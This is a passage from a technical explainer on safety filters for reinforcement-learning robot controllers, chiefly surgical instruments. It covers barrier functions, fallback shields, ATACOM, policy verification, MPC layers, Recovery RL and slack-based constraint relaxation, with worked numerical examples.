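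The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to explain how such filters work, though they see a filter as supplementing confidence in the main controller, not replacing it.

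### The barrier condition

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Reachability methods use the opposite sign. For the instrument, $h$ can be the distance from the tip to the vessel. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays in the safe set if $h$ never falls while the system is on the boundary.

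That result doesn't tell a filter what to do before the tip reaches the boundary. A rule that $h$ must never fall anywhere would be safe but useless, because the tip could never move closer to the vessel from any distance. The barrier condition lets $h$ fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number called the gain. To see why this is enough, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

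$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t}h\big) = e^{\alpha t}\,(\dot h + \alpha h) \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

A distance that starts positive therefore stays positive. Control engineers call this property forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

The filter has to turn this condition into a limit on commands. For many robots, the state changes as $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ is the motion without any command and $g$ describes the effect of the command $u$. The condition is then linear in $u$, and the filter can look for the permitted command closest to the policy's proposal $u_\pi$:

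$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

This is a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear limits, and a computer can usually solve it fast enough to run at every step. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, demonstrated the approach on cruise control and lane keeping. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this form of the program, with a constant gain, though the theory also allows other increasing functions of $h$ in place of $\alpha h$.

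### The instrument in one dimension

Suppose the tip moves straight towards the vessel and the robot can set the tip's speed $u$ directly. The distance then shrinks at rate $u$, so $\dot h = -u$ and the condition becomes $u \le \alpha h$. With a gain $\alpha$ of 2 per second, the approach speed may not exceed $2h$. The table shows what happens when the policy keeps requesting 15 mm/s.

| Distance to vessel | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
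|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 20 mm/s | 15 mm/s |
| 5 mm | 10 mm/s | 10 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 2 mm/s | 2 mm/s |
| 0.1 mm | 0.2 mm/s | 0.2 mm/s |

The filter first intervenes when the tip is 7.5 mm from the vessel, half a second before the tip would otherwise reach it. The filter slows the tip, which then takes about a second to come within 1 mm of the vessel and never reaches it.

Only the motion towards the vessel changes. If the tip is 1 mm from the vessel and the policy requests 15 mm/s towards it and 8 mm/s along it, the closest permitted command is 2 mm/s towards the vessel and 8 mm/s along it.

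The gain $\alpha$ sets how early the filter acts. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the filter starts to slow the same approach at 30 mm, which could make work near the vessel very slow. With a gain of 10, slowing starts only at 1.5 mm, so the tip has to brake hard. A tip that follows the limit exactly decelerates at $\alpha$ times its speed. At 15 mm/s, this is 30 mm/s² for a gain of 2 and 150 mm/s² for a gain of 10. The tip in the earlier braking example could manage only 100 mm/s², so its highest usable gain at that speed is about 6.7.

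A high gain also requires frequent updates. If the robot holds the permitted speed for a time $\Delta t$, the distance falls from $h$ to $h(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)$. With a gain of 12 and ten updates per second, a tip that starts 1 mm from the vessel ends up 0.2 mm inside it.

Some older filters intervene only at the edge of a precomputed safe set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) converts such a set into a barrier function, so that a single parameter controls how strongly the filter intervenes. The paper also describes a faster, learned approximation, but the guarantees apply only to the exact version.

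The condition still works if a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set. At 1 mm inside the no-go region, $h$ is −1 and a gain of 2 requires the tip to retreat at 2 mm/s or more. Ames and colleagues (2019) consider this useful because noise and modelling errors can push a real system over the boundary. Retreating cannot undo damage to a vessel, so the no-go region has to extend beyond the vessel wall so that recovery starts before contact.

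### When no command is permitted

The quadratic program has a solution only if at least one command satisfies every limit. By definition, a control barrier function $h$ ensures that, in every state, some command within the actuators' limits satisfies its constraint. If $h$ is valid and adds the only constraint besides the actuator limits, the program always has a solution, but a valid $h$ is hard to find.

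Distance alone is not valid for a tip with limited brakes. At 1 mm from the vessel and 20 mm/s, the filter demands a speed of 2 mm/s, which the tip cannot reach in time. If the robot's command is an acceleration, the command does not even appear in $\dot h$, because acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only later. The barrier function therefore has to include speed. Hobbs and colleagues give one for this kind of motion. With distance $g$, approach speed $v$ and strongest braking $b$, it is

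$$h = 2bg - v^2$$

while the tip is approaching. This is positive exactly when the tip can stop before the vessel, so the filter protects the whole viable set. For more complex robots, Hobbs and colleagues warn that methods for finding such functions scale poorly and may produce a safe set much smaller than the viable set.

Constraints that are each reasonable can also conflict. Suppose the tip lies between a vessel and a nerve, 1 mm from each, and breathing pushes both towards it at 3 mm/s. With a gain of 2, neither distance may shrink faster than 2 mm/s. The tip must therefore move away from both the vessel and the nerve at 1 mm/s or more, which is impossible along the line between them. A higher gain only delays the conflict, because the gap keeps closing.

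A filter can also keep a robot safe but stuck. If the vessel lies directly between the tip and its target, the policy keeps commanding motion straight ahead. The closest permitted command is the same motion at a lower speed, so the tip creeps towards the vessel and never goes around it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses unwanted resting points of this kind, as well as endless loops and unbounded paths. These can arise even when the unfiltered controller would reach its target from any starting point. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists deadlock and cases with no solution as open problems for barrier filters.

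### Keeping a fallback available

Another kind of filter relies on a fallback manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, which avoids the search for a barrier function. It allows an action only if the fallback would still be safe afterwards. Reinforcement learning researchers often call such a filter a shield.

Let $\phi_b(t;x)$ be the state that the robot reaches after following the fallback for time $t$ from state $x$. Let $\varphi$ be a function that is positive or zero wherever the constraint holds, such as the distance to the vessel. The state $x$ passes the check if

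$$\varphi\big(\phi_b(t;x)\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_b(T;x)\in \mathcal{S}_b,$$

where $\mathcal{S}_b$ is a set of states in which the robot can safely remain, such as standing still outside the vessel. The shield predicts the state after the proposed action and applies this check. If the predicted state fails, the robot carries out the fallback instead, which the previous check has already shown to be safe. A robot that starts with a safe fallback therefore always has one, provided that the predictions are accurate.

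Suppose the shield checks actions every 0.1 seconds, and a tip moving at 20 mm/s needs 2 mm to stop. When the tip is 5 mm from the vessel, the shield allows another 0.1 seconds at that speed because 3 mm would remain. At 3.5 mm, only 1.5 mm would remain, so the shield blocks the action, and the tip brakes at once and stops 1.5 mm from the vessel. A barrier filter with a gain of 2 would already have limited the speed to 10 mm/s at 5 mm. The shield leaves the policy more freedom but intervenes more abruptly.

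The shield only has to simulate one manoeuvre from the current state, which is usually much easier than computing the viable set. Hobbs and colleagues add that this approach adapts easily when the surroundings change. However, a poor fallback can make the shield too cautious. A tip that is too close to a vessel to stop in time might still be able to steer past it, but a shield whose only fallback is braking would reject that state. Longer fallbacks are also harder to predict, and a simulation that checks only certain moments can miss a brief entry into the vessel between them.

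The fallback after a blocked action depends on the machine. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle. Stopping an instrument inside a patient is safe only if the tissue does not then move into the tip.

Some shields enforce rules about the order of events instead of positions. For example, a shield might stop a surgical robot from cutting a vessel before clamping it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* describes an algorithm that automatically builds shields from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. The algorithm needs some model of the system to identify unsafe actions.

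### Moving along the constraint surface

ATACOM, short for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold, builds a surface from the safety constraints and lets the policy choose only directions along it, instead of checking actions one at a time. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the method's developers, illustrates this with a sphere, where a point that always moves in a tangent direction stays on the surface.

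Staying out of a vessel is an inequality and doesn't define a surface by itself. ATACOM adds a slack variable $\mu$ that measures the remaining room, which for the tip is its distance to the vessel. If $k(s)\le 0$ means that state $s$ is safe, the surface consists of all pairs that satisfy

$$k(s) + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

Moving closer to the vessel uses up slack. The method makes the slack change at a rate $\beta\mu\,u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is an artificial command and $\beta$ a setting, so slack becomes harder to use as it runs out. In one dimension, a requested approach speed $u$ becomes

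$$u\,\frac{\beta\mu}{\sqrt{1+(\beta\mu)^2}} .$$

With $\beta = 2$ per millimetre, a request for 15 mm/s becomes 14.9 mm/s at a distance of 5 mm, 13.4 mm/s at 1 mm and 2.9 mm/s at 0.1 mm. With $\beta = 0.2$, the tip slows much earlier, to 10.6 mm/s at 5 mm and 2.9 mm/s at 1 mm. Motion parallel to the vessel wall does not change.

Two correction terms complete the command. One cancels any drift towards the boundary, including drift caused by an approaching obstacle, and the other pulls the system back to the surface after an error, with strength $\lambda$. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* that bounded disturbances then cause only bounded violations. If a disturbance can move the tip towards the vessel at up to 1 mm/s and $\lambda$ is 10 per second, the violation settles at 0.1 mm or less. The proof assumes that the actuators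 can always carry out the corrections.

ATACOM needs only matrix calculations, with no optimisation at each step. In a simulated quadrotor task, it was safer than a barrier filter that solves a quadratic program, especially under disturbances. Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to its gradual adjustment of actions near the boundary. When no command satisfies all constraints, the quadratic program returns nothing, while ATACOM returns a least-squares compromise that keeps the software running but still breaks at least one constraint.

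### Tests of ATACOM on real robots

In the strongest demonstration, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-jointed arm to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. Constraints kept the joints within their limits and stopped the arm from striking the table. A policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of its simulated shots but only 12% of its real ones, mainly because the real arm and puck moved differently from the simulated ones. The researchers then continued training the policy on the real robot for 3,000 shots, which took about 24 hours. Its success rate rose to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planning method, and the largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero.

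ATACOM made this practice on hardware possible by limiting every exploratory action, though the robot could damage only itself and a table.

In simulated versions of the game, about 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation when ATACOM used an accurate model of the robot. These violations happened mostly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and the arm followed commands imperfectly. Violations were generally more common when the model overstated the arm's top speed, because ATACOM then requested speeds that the arm could not reach.

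Liu and colleagues (2024) also tested the method with moving obstacles in a simple two-dimensional simulation, where conflicts between constraints are easier to produce. The simulation had ten obstacles, each moving in a fixed circle at up to the robot's speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of runs when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, 64% when it estimated velocities from noisy positions, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. The collisions in the runs with exact velocities occurred when several constraints were active and no action could satisfy them all.

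In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), Liu, Zhang and colleagues applied ATACOM to a mobile robot with an arm. A neural network estimated the distance from points on the arm to a shelf or a person, and these distances served as constraints. In 25 trials on the real robot, the arm reached for objects on a bookcase with a 90% success rate and no collisions.

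In another 25 trials, the robot delivered a cup filled with sugar instead of water while a person reached for things in the same space and ignored the robot. It succeeded in 96% of trials and never touched the person, and the closest approach averaged 18.5 cm. With no collisions in 25 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. Simulated training for this task had produced about nine collisions in two million steps. A motion-capture system tracked the person's position throughout, and Liu and colleagues (2022) say their method needs perfect perception to ensure safety.

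The original ATACOM weakens every motion perpendicular to a constraint's boundary, including motion away from it, so a robot near the boundary has trouble leaving. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* modifies the method to apply a constraint only when an action would bring the robot closer to its boundary. In simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks, the change led to faster learning and generally better final performance. Violations stayed close to zero, although they were somewhat higher early in training because the robot moved more freely. The modified method also kept its performance when $\beta$ was low and the margin around each constraint was wide.

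Neither version plans far ahead, so every step can be safe until the robot has no safe move left. The Robohub article compares this to prey that can dodge each predator but not a group that surrounds it. The viable set is meant to solve this problem.

### Limiting force instead of position

A barrier function can also limit force when the robot commands only its motion, if the engineer knows roughly how force responds to that motion. *Haptic Shared Control Framework with Interaction Force Constraint* (Qin, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested this for retinal membrane peeling, in which a surgeon removes a very thin layer from the back of the eye. The forces are mostly too small to feel, and the retina cannot regenerate.

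In their system, a person moves a handheld device and a robot copies the motion at a tenth of its size. No reinforcement learning is involved, but the filter would work in the same way with a policy in place of the person. The barrier function is the remaining force allowance, $h = F_{\max} - F$. Qin and colleagues model the tissue as a spring of stiffness $k$, so moving at speed $u$ raises the force at rate $ku$. The barrier condition then becomes

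$$k\,u \le \alpha\,(F_{\max} - F), \quad\text{or}\quad u \le \frac{\alpha\,(F_{\max}-F)}{k}.$$

The force limit was 20 millinewtons (mN). With a gain of 20 per second and a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the tip may move at up to 0.4 mm/s in the direction that raises the force when the force is 10 mN, but at only 0.04 mm/s when it is 19 mN. A quadratic program applies the limit separately in three directions and otherwise leaves the person's motion unchanged. The handheld device also pushes back, so the person can feel the tissue force and the filter's corrections.

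The filter needs no model of the robot's mechanics, but it depends on the assumed tissue stiffness. If the tissue is twice as stiff as assumed, the effect is the same as doubling the gain. In theory the force still stays below the limit, but a robot that updates its commands too slowly could overshoot it.

Qin and colleagues used a 5 mm piece of tape to represent the membrane and stuck it to foam, which represented the retina. The forceps entered through a 3 mm hole in a piece of cardboard, as they would through the wall of an eye. Optical fibres in the forceps measured the force. One novice practised each control method for ten minutes, then peeled the tape once with each.

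| Control method | Peak force in any direction | Time above 20 mN | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control only | 68.60 mN | 85.13% | 23.61 s |
| With force feedback | 58.53 mN | 81.64% | 97.71 s |
| With feedback and barrier filter | 20.44 mN | 1.72% | 343.8 s |

The peak force was 70% lower with the filter than with remote control alone. Slower movement probably doesn't explain most of this, because force feedback alone made the task four times as long and reduced the peak by only 15%. But one person did a single run with each method, so practice or chance could explain some or all of the difference.

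Qin and colleagues write that the force stayed within 20 mN throughout, but they measured a peak of 20.44 mN and about six seconds above the limit. The excess is small, and the barrier still came close to enforcing a hard limit on a real device.

The filtered run took almost 15 times as long as remote control alone. The filter kept stopping motion in the main peeling direction, so the novice moved in a zigzag instead. Qin and colleagues consider the time acceptable because six robot-assisted peeling operations on patients had a median time of 295 seconds.

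The limit also applies to each direction separately. With 20 mN in all three directions at once, the total force would be about 35 mN. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the combined force could tear the membrane too early, but a limit on the total might make peeling harder, since forces in other directions would count toward it.

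## Combining soft costs with forbidden regions

The filter for retinal peeling enforced only a force limit. An instrument beside a blood vessel needs both a cost limit for pressure on the surrounding tissue and a no-go region for the vessel.

### The joint problem

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the no-go region. The policy has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d, \quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[s_t\notin\mathcal{F}\ \text{for every } t\big]=1 .$$

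The region determines which policies are eligible, and the cost limit and the reward then choose among them. If $\Pi_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the set of policies that never enter the region, the same problem is

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\mathcal{F}}} J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

Suppose the instrument has three routes to its target, the cost is the number of steps of firm contact with tissue, and the limit is an average of 20 steps.

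| Route | Reward | Contact steps | Enters the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10 | In 1 run out of 100 |
| Close detour | 9 | 30 | Never |
| Wide detour | 6 | 10 | Never |

Training with the contact limit alone produces the direct route, which earns the most reward and is well within the limit. The joint problem excludes that route from the start. Its best solution is to take each detour in half of the runs, which averages 20 steps of contact and a reward of 7.5. An engineer who trained with the contact limit alone and then discarded unsafe policies would never see this mixture, because training would have produced only the direct route.

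Counting a puncture as a large amount of contact does not solve the problem. Even if one puncture counts as 500 steps of contact, the direct route averages $10 + 0.01\times 500 = 15$ steps and still meets the limit.

Adding a filter to the finished policy keeps the tip out of the vessel but can break the limit on average tissue contact. If the filter pushes the tip sideways through tissue and adds 15 steps of contact to each run, the direct route's average rises from 10 steps of contact to 25. The average cost therefore has to be measured on runs with the filter on.

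The two constraints can also be impossible to satisfy together. If the close detour were the only safe route, the designer would have to raise the contact limit to 30 or give up the task. Shrinking the no-go region would also make the problem formally solvable, but it would put the vessel at risk.

The opposite mistake is to enforce a soft cost as if it were a hard limit. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example with a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, which gives an expected reward and an expected cost of 0.5 each. A strict shield blocks one of those actions, so the agent can never find this policy. Requiring every run to stay within the limit also rules it out, because one possible run has a cost above 0.5.

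### What four designs secure

Engineers usually handle the soft cost during training and enforce the forbidden region with a separate mechanism. Four designs are common, and they differ in the protection they offer.

| Design | Protection for the no-go region | Treatment of soft costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with soft costs, then verify and select | Proof that the policy never chooses a forbidden action for inputs in a stated range | Average limit or penalty during training | The rules may not match the real danger |
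| Train with soft costs and filter at run time | No entry, if the model and sensors are accurate | Average limit or penalty, which the filter can upset | Errors in the model or in the position of the region |
| Switch to a learned recovery policy near danger | Lower probability of entry | The task policy can have its own costs | The risk estimate and the recovery policy can both fail |
| Keep some limits strict and give others slack | No entry, if the strict limits are compatible and the model is accurate | Soft limits yield at a price, one step at a time | Small concessions can add up over a run |

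### How a verifier checks a policy

Suppose a network gives each action a score and the robot takes the action with the highest score. To prove that the robot never takes a forbidden action, a verifier has to show that, for every input in a stated range, some other action scores higher. Testing the network on examples cannot prove this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, passed intervals of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to bound each action's score. Wide intervals often fail to prove which action scores higher. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the forbidden action scores $x$ and another action scores $x+0.2$. The other action always scores higher, but the two scores have the ranges $[0,1]$ and $[0.2,1.2]$, which overlap. If the verifier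 splits the input range into ten equal pieces, the two ranges no longer overlap on any piece. On the first, for example, they are $[0,0.1]$ and $[0.2,0.3]$.

But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting the range of each of 16 inputs in half produces 65,536 pieces, and a camera image has many thousands of inputs.

The proof also covers only one decision at a time. It shows which actions the network avoids for certain inputs, but not where the robot ends up after a hundred decisions. To conclude that the robot never enters a forbidden region, an engineer also needs a model of how each action moves the robot.

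### The colonoscopy study

Corsi and colleagues made verification manageable by reducing the endoscope's camera image to a four-by-four grid. Each square holds an average brightness between 0 and 1, so the network has 16 inputs. The network chooses among five actions: turn up, down, left or right, or keep the current direction. The capsule advances at 3 mm/s with every action.

The reward was 10 for reaching the end of the colon, with small deductions for touching the wall and for the remaining distance. Ordinary training used PPO with this reward. Constrained training used PPO-Lagrangian and added the limit of 500 steps of wall contact. A single collision can last for many steps, so the limit is not a count of collisions.

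The four hard rules forbid only turns towards a bright edge of the image. An edge counts as bright if its squares have a brightness of 0.8 to 1 and all other squares are at 0.6 or below. The verification program VeriNet checked each policy against each rule.

Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies from different random starting points on the hardest of four simulated colons. For each training method, they verified the 300 policies that reached the end most reliably with the fewest collisions.

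| Bright edge | Ordinary policies that break the rule | Constrained policies that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 300 | 221 |
| Lower | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that obey all four rules** | **0** | **3** |

The study tested whether reducing violations of the soft constraint could eliminate violations of the hard ones. Doing so reduced hard violations but rarely eliminated them. Across the four rules, failed checks fell from 793 to 633, or by about 20%. They fell by about a third for the left edge but only 4% for the right.

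Obeying one rule also seems to make it harder to obey the others. If compliance with each rule were independent, we would expect about ten constrained policies to obey all four, given the pass rates in the table, but only three did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that policies that learned to avoid one hard limit were more likely to move towards another.

Even a low pass rate can be enough when training takes little compute. If 1% of candidates pass, an engineer who verifies 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes. Selecting by proof also avoids favoring lucky policies, because a proof does not depend on which inputs were tested, whereas the best score among 300 policies in a finite test is partly due to luck. Selection did not spoil navigation here, since one of the three verified policies took a shorter path than the ordinary policy in three of the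 four colons.

The properties VeriNet proved concern brightness, though, which is only a proxy for the risk of perforation. Perforation depends on how hard and at what angle the endoscope presses on the wall, and the network receives neither as input. Fluid, polyps and different lighting could change how the image looks, and Corsi and colleagues leave them to future work. The rules also do not cover squares with a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8, or images in which the whole view is bright. Because the capsule never stops, a policy that satisfies all four rules could still drive into a wall directly ahead.

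### The tissue-retraction study

Two years earlier, Pore and colleagues had used verification to measure how unsafe a policy was. Their simulated surgical arm had to grasp the fat that covers a kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. The soft constraint subtracted a fixed penalty of 1 from the reward whenever the instrument left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ. The hard constraints were eleven limits on movement in different directions, some for the approach and some for the lift.

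For each limit, Pore and colleagues calculated a violation rate, the share of the input range in which the policy chooses an unsafe action. The average was 27.02% without the penalty and 3.07% with it. The penalised policy had a rate of zero for nine of the eleven limits. Most of the remaining violations were on the side of the workspace next to the spinal column, where the rate fell from 91.4% to 24.4%. They point out that the average hides such differences, and that some limits matter more than others because breaking them does more damage.

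The penalty had almost no effect on task performance. After the lift, an average of 42% of the tumour's surface was visible without the penalty and 41% with it.

Policies did not reliably obey limits that the penalty left out. For one policy, the penalty covered only three of the limits on the approach. The policy obeyed those three but broke another approach limit across that limit's entire input range. If a designer forgets a limit, the policy may therefore avoid every listed danger by moving towards the one that was left out.

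Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but this holds only if the robot visits the unsafe part of the input range no more often than that part's share of the range. A policy that is unsafe in 3% of the range could spend half its time there. In 1,000 simulated runs, the penalised policy rarely met an unsafe input, so its actual risk in that simulator was probably lower than the violation rate.

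### Separating strategy from constraints in blood vessels

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) restrained the policy while it was running, which neither of the earlier studies did. Their paper, *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution*, describes a robot that pushes and rotates a guidewire, a thin wire that leads other instruments through the arteries. A policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) outputs a speed and a rotation. A second layer then adjusts this output using model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead with a model, carries out only the first step and then plans again.

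Let $u_{\text{RL}}$ be the policy's proposal, $x_k$ the predicted state of the wire's tip and $x_{\text{ref},k}$ a reference path towards the target. Apart from a term for the final state, the layer minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\Big(\|x_k-x_{\text{ref},k}\|_{Q}^2+\|u_k-u_{\text{RL}}\|_{R}^2\Big),$$

where $Q$ and $R$ are weights. The plan must respect the limits of the motors, a limit on how sharply the wire turns, and a maximum distance between the tip and the centreline of the vessel. The last condition serves as the no-go region. Because the layer also follows a reference path, it can change a proposal that was already safe, unlike a filter that only makes the smallest necessary correction.

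In simulation, the combined system reached its target in 146 of 150 runs across three arteries, compared with 138 for SAC alone, and needed about 23% fewer steps. Chen and colleagues did not report how often either system crossed the vessel boundary in simulation, so these results show better navigation but not how well the system protected the vessel.

In 20 physical trials in a silicone model of blood vessels at 36.8 °C, the wire reached its target 18 times and never crossed the boundary. The layer intervened when the wire was close to buckling or to the boundary. With no violations in 20 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. There was no physical test of the policy without the layer. The boundary condition also applies only to the tip, in the plane of the image, but the rest of the wire can press on the vessel too.

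Two details make it harder to tell which part of the system provided the safety. Chen and colleagues describe a reward penalty for coming too close to the vessel wall in one passage, but write in another that the reward did not enforce the boundary, so that the policy could focus on navigation. They also varied the weight of the MPC layer from 0 to 1 and chose 0.1, although they write that the layer has little corrective effect below 0.2. A strict constraint should hold at any weight, and they do not explain how the weight enters the optimisation.

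### Switching to a recovery policy

Both verification and MPC need someone to write down the danger in advance, as a rule or a model. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learned it from data instead. They trained a task policy that only pursues reward and a recovery policy that only tries to reduce risk. A safety critic decides which of them controls the robot. It estimates

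$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\,c_{t+k}\Big],$$

where the cost is 1 at a violation, which ends the run. Without discounting, this is the probability of a future violation. The robot carries out the task policy's action if the estimate is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$, and otherwise carries out the recovery policy's action.

The critic and the recovery policy need training on examples of violations before the robot starts the task, so Thananjeyan and colleagues collected some by deliberately steering towards obstacles. Without this training, the method performed much worse. Such data are easy to collect in simulation or with plastic obstacles, but not near a patient's blood vessels.

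Recovery RL was tested on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for laboratory use. The robot had to move its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times higher than the next best method's. In six simulated tasks, it was 2 to 20 times higher. This ratio is useful when a violation wastes time or breaks a part. It can mislead for a no-go region, because a robot that succeeds twice as often doubles its score even if it enters the region just as often.

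The threshold and the discount factor together determine how early the recovery policy takes over. On the surgical robot, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.55 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.05. A certain collision five steps ahead has an estimated risk of $0.55^5\approx 0.050$, just enough to trigger the switch. A collision with a probability of one half triggers it only three steps ahead. A higher discount factor triggers the switch earlier, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, the critic's risk estimates are high for so many states that they no longer distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

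Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In a simulated task in which the robot had to pull out a block without toppling others, it was in control for more than 95% of violations, so the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy could not avoid it. They find this encouraging, because the same signal could be used to call a human supervisor. On the surgical robot's obstacle task, however, the critic failed to flag the danger before any of the violations, and a supervisor who relied on it would have received no warning.

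Recovery RL thus makes entering a forbidden region less likely but does not rule it out. In theory, a threshold of zero with no discounting would make the constraint hard, but only if the critic were exact and a safe action always existed. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

### Letting some limits yield

When a filter's limits conflict, it can relax some of them. The designer decides in advance which ones by adding a slack variable, which measures how far a limit is exceeded. The filter's objective includes a penalty for using this slack.

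Suppose the tip is 1 mm from a vessel that breathing pushes towards it at 3 mm/s. With a barrier gain of 2 per second, the tip must retreat at 1 mm/s or more. Soft tissue lies behind the tip, and the limit on force allows it to retreat at only 0.4 mm/s. No speed satisfies both. If only the force limit has slack $\delta$, and $u$ is the speed of retreat, the filter solves

$$\min_{u,\ \delta\ge 0}\ (u-u_\pi)^2+p\,\delta^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\ge 1,\qquad u\le 0.4+\delta .$$

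If the policy's proposed action is to stay still, the solution is $u=1$ and $\delta=0.6$ for any penalty weight $p$. The tip satisfies the distance condition for the vessel but presses harder on the tissue than the force limit allows.

If both limits instead have slack with the same high penalty, the filter divides the shortfall equally between them and commands a retreat at about 0.7 mm/s, which is too slow to meet the vessel's limit. Making the penalty on the vessel's slack a hundred times larger reduces the vessel's share of the shortfall to about 0.006 mm/s. When limits conflict, squared penalties always leave a small violation of each one that has slack, so the vessel's limit should have no slack.

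According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, filters that combine a barrier with a stability goal relax the stability goal and keep the barrier strict. Other methods relax the barrier itself, adding slack so that the optimization always has a solution. The review warns that safety then becomes a matter of degree, that engineers choose the penalty for slack largely by trial and error, and that slack can hide errors in the model. If a filter uses slack constantly, the cause may be a wrong estimate of tissue stiffness rather than a real conflict between constraints.

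Slack on the force limit does not help when two strict limits conflict, as when a vessel lies on one side and a nerve on the other. It also applies to one step at a time, without accounting for earlier excesses. A hundred small excesses of force could together exceed the average limit $d$, even if each was the best choice available. The designer can address this by counting each use of slack as a cost, so that the policy learns to avoid situations that need it.

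### How a filter changes what the policy learns

When a filter replaces an action, the learning algorithm can record either the action the policy requested or the one the robot executed. Suppose the tip is 1 mm from the vessel and the policy requests 15 mm/s, but the filter allows only 2 mm/s. The tip moves a little and earns a small reward. The algorithm learns how the filtered robot responds if it credits that reward to the 15 mm/s request. If it credits the executed 2 mm/s instead, it learns how the robot itself moves, but not what happens when the policy requests 15 mm/s.

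Recovery RL credits the outcome to the proposed action. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that without this step the robot rarely completed the block task, because the task policy kept proposing unsafe actions without learning what they led to. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain that which action to store depends on the algorithm. Methods such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's own actions, must store the proposed action. Methods that can learn from other sources, such as SAC, can store either the proposed action or the filter's correction, which they treat as expert advice.

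Some systems store both the action the policy proposed and the action the robot executed. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the proposed action to train the policy and the executed action to train a model of how the robot moves. Training takes more computing time if the critic evaluates executed actions, because the algorithm has to run the safety filter on every future action it considers. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this made training about six times slower.

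Crediting the proposed action also causes a problem, because different requests can produce the same motion. At 1 mm from the vessel, requests for 5, 10 and 15 mm/s all result in 2 mm/s and earn the same reward. The critic learns to value these requests equally, which gives the policy no direction in which to improve. The Koopman study calls this action aliasing and reports that it can stall training if it affects much of the action range early on.

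A penalty on corrections restores the direction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract

$$\alpha\,\|a_{\text{proposed}}-a_{\text{executed}}\|^2$$

from the reward. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a request for 15 mm/s costs 1.69 and a request for 5 mm/s costs 0.09, so the policy learns to move towards the 2 mm/s that the filter permits. The penalty arrives before any violation and grows with the size of the correction. A penalty for entering the vessel would never apply, because the filter prevents entry.

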